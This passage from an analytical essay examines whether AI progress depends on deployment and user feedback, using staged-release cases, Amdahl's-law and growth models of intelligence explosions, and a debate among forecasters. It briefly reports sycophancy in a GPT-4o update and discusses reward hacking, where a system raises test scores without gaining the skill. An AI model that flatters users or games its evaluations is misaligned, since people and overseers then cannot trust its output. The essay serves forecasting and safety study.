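The AI judges get better at finding faults as models improve. GPT-5 found more real faults with fewer false alarms than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than o1. Developers may therefore need fewer conversations to discover a fault, but they still need people to have those conversations.

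### The case for gradual release

If some faults appear only in use, a company can release a model in stages, starting with a few people and widening access as it fixes the faults they find. A fault that reaches 10,000 people does less damage than one that reaches 500 million, and the developer learns about it either way. Testing privately for longer and then releasing to everybody at once would expose the most people to whatever the tests missed. Staged release also lets a developer check its forecasts against real behaviour before more people depend on the model.

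OpenAI already does some of this. It ran an A/B test on GPT-4o before the full rollout, and afterwards it proposed an extra stage for volunteers to try some models and give direct feedback. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company offered GPT-6 Astra to customers in its Daybreak programme before making it widely available.

The GPT-4o case complicates this argument, because the A/B test was a gradual release and gave a misleading result. Starting small helps only if the developer measures the right thing and is willing to stop. The first users may also differ from later ones. For example, selected business customers are unlikely to show a developer how the public will use an assistant for advice about a divorce.

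Some harms are also too serious to allow just so developers can learn from them. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within a day, but nobody can recall stolen data or undo a successful attack on a hospital. For such harms, OpenAI itself wants testers' deliberate attacks and targeted searches for rare failures alongside replay.

There is also an ethical objection, since early users bear the risk while the company gets most of the information. Volunteers agree to talk to an experimental model, but people in an A/B test may not know they are doing so. A company that earns money from releasing a model also has a reason to overestimate how much safety research it is doing in the process.

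These objections suggest treating each stage as an experiment, with a stated list of faults to look for and a result that would stop the rollout, but they don't show that waiting would teach a developer more. OpenAI moved toward this experimental approach after the rollback by committing to block launches over deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the A/B test looked good.

### Sorting the faults

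The cases so far suggest a rough division by what it takes to notice a fault.

| How the fault comes to light | Examples | Does discovery need outside users? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone specifies it and builds a test | Jailbreaks, deception, exceeding authorised scope, sycophancy | Usually not |
| It turns up across a large number of varied conversations | Calculator hacking, the data-deleting macro | Partly, since past traffic and staff can reveal the more common ones |
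| It develops over months of use | Emotional reliance, harm from repeated bad advice | Long-term use, though not necessarily by customers |

Sycophancy belongs in the first row even though OpenAI discovered it through release, because a known test could have caught it. Other faults can move into that row over time, because once users reveal a fault, the developer can write a test to find it in later models. But new uses keep bringing new faults, and people use a more capable model in ways that nobody tried with the old one.

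Emotional reliance is the hardest fault to detect quickly. A single affectionate reply may be harmless, and the user may rate it highly. The harm comes if the user gradually stops talking to anyone else, which no single reply reveals. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update but hadn't yet made it part of the release process. Journalists brought some harm to light. A New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy.

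Replay doesn't help much here because it regenerates one reply in a conversation the person had with another model, so it can't show how three months with the new model would have changed them. Simulated users might eventually fill some of the gap, but those in the customer-service tests imitated people poorly even in a single conversation.

A developer can study reliance without a public release by recruiting people and following them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to a randomised controlled study of chatbots' psychosocial effects. A trial like this can include a control group, which ordinary product data lacks, and it can stop if participants are coming to harm. But it takes a fixed amount of time. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its first year, it would have replaced a version twice before a six-month trial of that version ended.

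## What a feedback delay does in models of an intelligence explosion

A feedback delay slows AI research only when a later step has to wait for the feedback. A six-month trial, for example, doesn't hold up the next model if the developer keeps building while the trial runs. When a step does have to wait, simple arithmetic shows how much the wait would slow research.

### A ten-day test in a ninety-day cycle

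Suppose a company spends 80 days researching and training a model, tests it on users for 10 days, and starts on the next model only when the test is over. If AI agents then make the 80 days of work ten times faster, the cycle falls from 90 days to 8 + 10 = 18. The work goes ten times faster, but new models arrive only five times as often. In general, if $s$ is the share of the cycle that nobody can shorten and the rest becomes $k$ times faster,

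$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

In the example $s$ is 10/90 and $k$ is 10. However large $k$ becomes, the speed-up can't exceed $1/s$, which here is 9.

Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law, and it applies to organisations as well as computers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing so much code at the company that human review had become a new bottleneck.

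The table shows how the result changes with the length of the user test. Five hours is roughly Cursor's cycle for live training, and 28 days is how long it takes to learn whether people still use a product four weeks after trying it. Each row compares a company with its own starting pace, so the 28-day row starts from a cycle of 108 days.

| Length of the user test | Other work 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
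|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 2.0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 5 hours | 2.0 | 9.8 | 80 | 385 |
| 10 days | 1.8 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 9 |
| 28 days | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

If AI doubles the speed of the other work, a ten-day test lowers the overall pace by a tenth compared with no wait. If AI speeds up that work a hundredfold, the same test lowers the pace by more than nine-tenths. A wait that hardly matters today could therefore become the main limit later, even if the test gets no longer.

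These figures assume that everything else in the cycle can be shortened, which is unrealistic because experiments and training runs take time on chips however clever the researchers are. Suppose a third of the 80 days is computing time that no amount of extra labour can reduce. Making the rest ten times faster then speeds up the cycle 2.5-fold without the user test and 2.1-fold with it. A company with more bottlenecks elsewhere would gain less from removing the user test.

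### Carrying on while the test runs

The company in the example can start the next model on the day the test begins instead of waiting for it to end. This puts the test outside the loop and restores the full tenfold speed-up.

The drawback is that the feedback arrives late. At the original pace, the results come in after 10 days, when the team still has 70 days to work on the next model. At ten times that pace, the next model is finished after 8 days, so the results can only help with the one after it. At a hundred times the pace, the company finishes a dozen models before it gets user feedback on the first. That feedback is still useful if all of those models share the fault that users complained about. If each model has new faults, the company only has feedback on the faults of older models, like researchers training on old WildChat logs.

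Some evidence suggests that researchers turn to other work when something holds up their main project. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on Astra, an unreleased model, because early tests suggested it might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power the company used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. The delay came from a safety restriction and not a wait for users, the figures cover a single week, and computing power in use isn't necessarily producing valuable research. Still, the shift suggests that a company waiting for users would lose less than the serial formula implies, because it would work on something else in the meantime.

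### What a minimum cycle time rules out

The examples so far apply a single speed-up to an otherwise steady cycle. In an intelligence explosion, each AI system helps to build a better one, which then works faster still. Economists often model this with the growth equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $A$ is some measure of AI ability, $k$ is a constant, and $r$ says how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If $r$ is 1, ability grows exponentially. If $r$ is greater than 1, the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. With $r$ = 2, for example, and both $k$ and the starting ability set to 1, the solution is $A = 1/(1-t)$, which goes to infinity at $t$ = 1.

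That equation treats progress as continuous, as though every small improvement went straight back into research. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that real improvements come in steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore writes the growth as

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n), \qquad t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

where $A_n$ is ability after $n$ trips round the loop, $f$ gives the size of the next gain, and $T_n$ is the *generation time*, the time that the $n$th trip takes. He proves that ability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two things hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one. Falling short on either can't be made up for by doing better on the other.

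A 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, meets both conditions. If AI researchers double the speed of computers, they also double their own speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Shrinking generation times are not enough by themselves. If they are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum grows without limit, so there is no vertical asymptote however much each generation contributes.

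A compulsory user test would set a minimum time for each generation, which would break the first condition. Suppose the 80 days of work halve with every generation. Without a test, infinitely many generations would take 80 + 40 + 20 + … = 160 days in total. With a ten-day test, the cycles last 90, 50, 30, 20 and 15 days and keep shrinking towards 10. The company completes only two generations in the first 160 days and 20 by the end of a year, when it is producing a new one about every ten days.

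That is still extremely fast. If each generation doubles the system's ability, 20 of them multiply it by about a million. That growth is exponential, but growth can be faster than exponential even with a fixed ten-day cycle if the gains increase more than in proportion to ability. For example, if ability starts at 2 and every generation adds the square of the current ability, it goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in 40 days. A minimum cycle time rules out infinite growth by a particular date, but it doesn't rule out enormous growth.

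Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes ability will reach infinity, since some limit will stop the process first. His result is more useful as a guide to how ability grows before that limit. He thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. In the sequence he finds plausible, progress begins at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the cycle. When the cycle can't get any shorter, progress settles at a new, much faster exponential rate and eventually levels off.

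A user test would set that new rate only if it were the longest step that couldn't overlap with the others. A 28-day test might be, but a five-hour one probably wouldn't. Other loops also have minimum times, which according to Ord range from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for designing the successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains tend to run out.

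Growth slower than a singularity could still be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Skipping the test

A company could also leave out the user test and accept slower progress in the skills that depend on it. What this would cost depends on how much AI research needs those skills. Economists have a standard formula for combining inputs that can partly stand in for each other. If skills that users gate improve $u$-fold and all other skills improve $v$-fold, the gain in research ability is

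$$G = \big[\,w\,u^{\rho} + (1-w)\,v^{\rho}\,\big]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the user-gated skills, and $\sigma$, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily strength in one kind of skill makes up for weakness in the other. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, $u^w v^{1-w}$.

Suppose the skills that depend on user feedback have a weight of 0.2 and only double, while everything else improves 100-fold. With moderate substitution ($\sigma$ = 1), research ability improves by a factor of $100^{0.8} \times 2^{0.2}$, or about 46, which is nearly half the improvement it would have with no dependence on users. With strong complements ($\sigma$ = 0.2, so $\rho$ = −4), the term for the other skills is negligible, and the result is $(0.2/2^4)^{-1/4}$, or about 3, so most of the 100-fold improvement elsewhere adds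 little to research ability.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if user-gated skills have weight 0.2 | Gain if they have weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (moderate substitution) | 46 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 29 |
| 0.2 (strong complements) | 3.0 | 4.2 |

In the bottom row, cutting the weight to a quarter makes little difference. If research can't work around a missing skill, that skill holds back all of the research, even if it seems to be a small part of the job. So even if users contribute only a little to research ability, waiting for them could still matter a lot.

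The middle row has a close relative in a September 2026 paper by a group of economists and AI researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a training process with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, so that its overall efficiency $A$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If both parts start at 2, the overall efficiency is 1. Making the second part ten times as efficient raises it to 1.8, and no further improvement in that part can raise it above 2. Progress comes in a spurt and then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first part. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of days.

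### Does AI research need what users teach?

Some evidence from inside the companies seems to fit models in which the inputs to AI research are strong complements. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The models are weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude for a better next step. An AI judge that knew how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's own move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

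OpenAI found a similar imbalance. High-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of what its coding agents write. A human had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

This shows that people still supply something scarce, but not that those people have to be customers. A company can learn from its own researchers' sessions which experiments were worth running, as Anthropic did, and the results eventually show whether an experiment was a good idea. Research judgment could therefore remain a bottleneck for years without any involvement from users.

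Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, comes closer to making a case that AI progress depends on users. Lambert argues that a model can score higher on accuracy without people finding it more productive. He also argues that AI agents are good at improving one measure at a time, while the best researchers make many things work together. He says the last 1–3% of performance in post-training accounts for over 90% of the difficulty, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. If the goal is a model that makes people more productive, an automated researcher needs people to tell it whether it has succeeded.

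An intelligence explosion, however, depends on the productivity of AI research. The company's own researchers can judge that as soon as a model finishes training, without waiting for feedback from the public.

The training experiments also suggest a low weight for skills that only the public can teach. Users' replies did little to improve small models' general scores, and Composer's large gains came mainly from simulated coding sessions. There is almost no evidence on the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues mention an inconclusive attempt to estimate how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other, which is a simpler question. A company could directly test how customers' feedback affects research by giving its researchers two versions of a model, one trained with that feedback and one without, and comparing how much research they get done.

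An intelligence explosion may also not depend on user feedback at all. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. If the skills that users teach are all broad, AI systems could get rapidly better at designing AI while the assistants that people use improve slowly. The split is a deliberate simplification, and Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress could spill over into broader skills. Ord similarly suggests that an explosion might stop short of skills whose results can't be scored cleanly, since even unlimited computing efficiency might not improve them.

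### Users as a source of money

Users also pay, and their money buys chips, so a late release could slow research even if the company learned nothing from users' reactions. Cunningham and colleagues include this as an economic loop in which more capable models earn more, and the earnings pay for the computing power and data that make the next models more capable.

A software intelligence explosion happens on fixed hardware, so it doesn't need revenue to buy more computing power, but AI progress in general does. Suppose a company's revenue triples every year, which is about the typical rate for AI companies according to Cunningham and colleagues. A delayed release that pushes the whole revenue curve back by three months would then lower revenue at any given date by 24%. If revenue paid for all the company's computing power, that would also be 24% lower.

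Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, a 1% increase in training compute came with a gain of about 0.065 points. At that rate, the three-month delay would lower a model's score by about 1.8 points, and a ten-day delay would lower it by about 0.2 points. For comparison, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 was one point.

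The cost of a short delay is probably smaller than that, since investors, not current revenue, fund most of the companies' spending. A test on users needn't delay revenue either, because the people in an A/B test may already be paying customers and everybody else keeps paying for the old model. A long delay would matter more, because investors who are paying for the next generation of chips want evidence that people will buy what the chips produce. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to help them estimate, among other things, how strongly funding responds to a better model.

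### How strong the research loop is now

None of these models implies an explosion unless AI speeds up AI research enough to begin with. Cunningham and colleagues define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI systems keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which says by what percentage one thing changes when another rises by 1%:

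$$\underbrace{\varepsilon_1}_{\text{research effort} \,\to\, \text{algorithms}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_2}_{\text{AI capability} \,\to\, \text{research effort}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_3}_{\text{algorithms} \,\to\, \text{AI capability}} > 1$$

They set $\varepsilon_1$ to about 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They set $\varepsilon_3$ to 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and the ECI. For the acceleration to sustain itself, $\varepsilon_2$ must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the ECI has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

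The estimate of the actual gain per index point starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of $4^{1/16}$ per point, or about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

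The fourfold estimate is probably too high, as Anthropic and Cunningham and colleagues agree, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic later wrote, in its August 2026 risk report, that AI makes its research significantly faster but that it doesn't believe AI has doubled its speed. If that is a fair measure of research effort, the gain is at most about 4% a point.

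Staff can produce four times as much while research goes less than twice as fast. By the serial formula, this would happen if more than a third of the research cycle hadn't sped up at all. Waiting for experiments to run is an obvious candidate for the part that didn't speed up, but there is no evidence in the figures that waiting for users is also part of it.

The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 times a year for pretraining small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of making a model. If the rate is 2.5 times a year, one estimate for pretraining the largest models, and everything else is unchanged, the threshold rises to about 18% a point. If the rate is 10 times a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% that the staff survey implies. But faster algorithmic progress may partly reflect faster growth in research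 effort, which would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but probably isn't self-sustaining yet.

Anthropic rates its research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI doing everything alone. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none of the areas measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. No standard method exists for this kind of measurement, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that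 the measurement carries the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The other tasks have presumably sped up too, but the index doesn't measure how much.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by a person in its research organisation. It also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction, and is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures of activity.

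Anthropic describes a speed-up of less than twofold. At that speed, a company like the one in the first example would lose at most a tenth of its pace to a ten-day test, even if the test stopped all other work. The loss would grow if research accelerated, and we can't predict from today's elasticities how far it will accelerate. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a vertical asymptote, because it depends on how returns and generation times behave at levels nobody has reached. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The same reports could include how much of each cycle, if any, the companies spend waiting for users.

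## The dispute over whether AI needs deployment

People who forecast AI progress disagree about how capable AI systems can become without contact with the outside world. Besides feedback from customers, research can have to wait for recordings of people at work, results from a factory, or several years of evidence on how a business fares after following an AI system's advice. One side thinks AI learns most kinds of work only by doing them, so companies have to deploy it first. The other thinks AI systems inside a company can first become very good at AI research and then pick up other work quickly.

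### Reed: no skill without practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives the fullest argument that deployment is necessary. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. He doubts that this would quickly produce *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is better than people at nearly everything, for these reasons:

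1. Becoming good at most kinds of work takes practice.
2. For most of that work, AI companies don't have data that a model could practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because for most tasks the data doesn't exist at all.
4. Simulations can't fix it either. Automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't understand, and some data comes into existence only when real people make choices.
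5. In most fields outside coding, the data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI system to raise its test scores without gaining the skills the tests are meant to measure, which would be reward hacking across a whole research programme.

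His evidence for the first premise is how uneven today's models are. They can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being able to practise law, and they lose at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says each one takes an engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed thinks that if reinforcement learning spread skills widely, AI companies would have shown it by now. Nathan Lambert's *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects, similarly says that generalisation happens sometimes but is messy to track. However, some skills do spread. The model in *Absolute Zero* got better at maths after practising programming. Companies may also buy environments because that is quicker than waiting for a more general method.

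The second and third premises depend on the difference between a description of a task and a record of somebody doing it. The internet has plenty of advice on negotiating but few complete records of negotiations. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the exception, because a software repository contains the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, AI would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to reach its present level in coding, and he thinks AI is in that position now for most other work.

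But "no data" is rarely literally true, because a company can pay people to do a job and record them. Reed concedes in a footnote that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras, but he counts this as real-world involvement too because it would be slow and expensive.

To support his claim about simulation, Reed cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. He also uses an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people reveal what they want through their choices, and nobody can collect that information before they choose. An AI system planning a restaurant, for example, can simulate the accounts and the kitchen, but there is no data on how diners react to a new menu until they read it. This argument is strongest when success consists of other people's choices, as in sales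 or elections, and has little bearing on whether a program runs. Reed makes an exception for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can be its own customer.

Reed also considers an AI system that leaves the data centre knowing little about the world but able to learn very quickly. He doubts that automated researchers could tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. He draws on the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who warns against picturing an AI company as cut off from the world. Reed also credits Bradley with the idea that tasks may shift as companies deploy AI. For example, if AI wrote all the routine contracts, lawyers would be left with the unusual ones, and recordings from before the change would contain few of those.

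### Patel: one model learning every job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not Kourabi's coauthor) thinks deployment will matter because of *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from one's work. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he points out that today's models lack this ability. His human editors improve over months by noticing small things, while a model loses what it has learned about his preferences when the session ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then having the next student read notes on what went wrong.

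If models could learn on the job, copies of one model could do different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks such a model might become superintelligent quite quickly without further improvement in algorithms.

The argument assumes that most jobs depend on workplace-specific skills that are too numerous and too changeable to build into a model in advance. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives the example of a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this would be easy to train for. Patel replies that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a separate training program for every such task.

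In Patel's account, someone has to invent continual learning before deployment can drive progress. Users may therefore contribute little to that invention but a great deal afterwards. Some people expect automated AI researchers to invent it, but Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

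Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to solve continual learning. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, written for the Dwarkesh Podcast after June 2026, Patel still treats continual learning as a future development.

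Patel seems to have changed his mind about how valuable a lead in deployment would be. In December 2025 he expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, while the millionth would be unlikely to see anything important that the others had missed. He also noted that supposed advantages such as user engagement with chatbots had done very little to reduce competition between AI companies. By the later essay, he expected the returns to being ahead to accelerate once deployment becomes part of training, because the best model will get the most complicated and useful work. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it, and Patel argues that with continual learning, a company that waited that long would lose four months of learning from deployment. But the loss would be smaller, because Anthropic's own staff were using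 the model during those months.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: the self-driving example

Self-driving cars are the usual example of AI that had to learn in the real world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars developed along a similar path but took decades, because safety and practical limits slow each round of learning.

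Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss two reasons AI progress might have one. Developers have to wait for a system to encounter failures it can learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's self-driving cars once crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly, which a developer would be unlikely to think of testing for. The noise bothered the neighbours, so a survey of passengers wouldn't have found the problem.

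The results of driving are fairly easy to check, since it is easy to tell whether a car has hit something. But it is hard for a self-driving system to meet enough rare situations without hurting anyone. So a checkable task can still need the real world if nobody can simulate it well or practise it safely. Most programming is easier to simulate and to practise safely, because an AI can work in a copy of a project, where a failed attempt wastes only some computing time.

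Narayanan and Kapoor's definitions also limit what the example shows. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses *invention* for new AI methods and *innovation* for the products and applications built with them. In slides for a talk, Narayanan says that adoption limits the speed of innovation. Slow adoption could therefore hold back a company's products while the company still invents better methods in the laboratory. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider thesis is about AI's effects on society, which depend on deployment whether or not models learn from it.

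The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe no longer apply. Narayanan, quoted by the publisher O'Reilly, doesn't expect self-improvement to be an exception to the usual pattern. The two sides disagree about whether self-improvement can get that far without deployment, and neither reply settles the question.

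### Davidson: learning algorithms transfer

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, addresses that question in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published in September. His argument has five steps:

1. AI research is itself a real-world setting for AI, and AI companies have full access to it.
2. They can therefore study where their systems fail at research and fix the weaknesses without outside help.
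3. AI that is superhuman at AI research will probably find learning algorithms at least as sample-efficient as people.
4. Learning algorithms transfer well to new fields, even though trained networks don't.
5. After the explosion, AI will therefore need only as much data on each job as companies can gather in months.

The fourth step, the most original, is that a learning algorithm can transfer to new tasks even when the network it trains can't. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm that trained it, can also train a network to play Go. Engineers designed the transformer, the type of network behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savannah, yet people use it for string theory. Davidson adds that AI companies will have an advantage over evolution because they can measure how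 well an algorithm transfers and keep improving it.

These examples show that a learning algorithm can work in a new field when there is plenty of data, but Davidson's argument needs one that works there with little data. AlphaZero had to play a huge number of games to get good at Go, which took only computing time because a program can simulate the board perfectly. The transformer also needed large datasets of images before it could label them. Davidson's only example of learning from little data is people, and they bring years of other experience to each new job. *Transformer* mentions a teenager learning to drive in about 20 hours as a sign of what is possible, but that teenager has already spent well over a decade learning how objects and people move.

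Davidson suggests developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and maths, then testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and government computer systems, along with a few real-world tasks. This answers part of Reed's objection, because digital work offers varied problems for comparing algorithms. The proposal is less convincing for work that depends on people's reactions. τ-bench was easier with simulated customers than with real ones, so an algorithm that learns quickly from simulated people might need much more data from real ones.

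*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the wider disagreement to a lack of strong evidence. A company could test transfer now by developing a learning algorithm on code and maths alone, then counting how many examples it needs to learn an unfamiliar job. If it needed only as many as a human trainee, the result would support Davidson, while needing thousands of times as many would support Reed, at least for today's algorithms.

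### Three delays that people merge

A shortage of data could delay the automation of AI research, lengthen the intelligence explosion that might follow, or delay AI's competence in the rest of the economy. People often argue about all three at once, and evidence for one delay can seem to support the others. When the three are considered separately, Davidson and Reed agree more than the titles of their work suggest. Reed's views in the table come partly from his interview with *Transformer*.

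| Possible delay | Reed | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Research consists of many skills that each need real-world experience | Plausible, and might be significant |
| The explosion itself | Could take several years longer | Slower, but he would be surprised if it took more than twice as long |
| Competence across the economy | Comes mostly through deployment in each field | Most work in competitive industries automated within a year of the explosion |

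### Automating AI research, and whether judgment is checkable

Davidson concedes that data might delay the automation of AI research, though he says this phase hasn't been his focus. Limits on data quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. Data on coding is abundant, but there is much less on research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the research process.

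These jobs need expert time. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that his company needs experts to design practice attacks on AI systems, and that the supply of good ones is limited. He warned that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop." The newsletter reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to find a way around the shortage. Either way, the public's use of a product wouldn't replace the experts.

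Research judgment falls between checkable and open-ended work. A researcher's hunch that one training method will beat another is fairly easy to check by Wei's conditions, because people agree on what success means and a program can rank the results. But each check may take days of computing time instead of seconds, and a good idea can fail because of a bug. Choosing what to study is harder to check. If a team spends six months on improving memory instead of planning, nobody finds out what six months on planning would have achieved.

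Judgment is easier to check when the goal is fixed than when researchers have to choose it. Customers can't help much with choosing experiments they never see. They can help with goals, for example by complaining that a model forgets what they told it last week. But a company's own researchers would probably notice that too, since they use the model every day.

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a similar division. Today's systems seem especially good at exploiting existing approaches where feedback is plentiful and clear, but it isn't obvious that they can create new ones and build them into the research loop. Reed likewise told *Transformer* that automated researchers may be weakest at coming up with new paradigms.

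A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter questions Davidson's order of events. Davidson expects an accelerating explosion to give AI roughly human sample efficiency, but the reader thinks there is a good chance that AI needs that efficiency before the explosion can start. The reader's reason is that a researcher's taste goes out of date as the field moves on, so AI has to keep renewing it from a small number of new results. In Davidson's account, people would at first keep doing the parts of research with little data, while AI made up for its weaknesses with speed and numbers.

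### The explosion itself

Davidson counts the explosion as starting when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He guesses that the two together would then supply about ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast, since $10^{0.5}$ is 3.2. After that, he expects data shortages to slow the explosion in two ways.

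He calls one of them a *paradigm tax*. Models can work with today's techniques partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI invents a new technique, no comparable body of material will exist, and a few AI-written papers won't make up for that. So AI might match people at using the transformer and then fall behind them again after inventing its successor. Companies could close the gap by generating large amounts of practice material or making training more sample-efficient, but either would take time and computing power.

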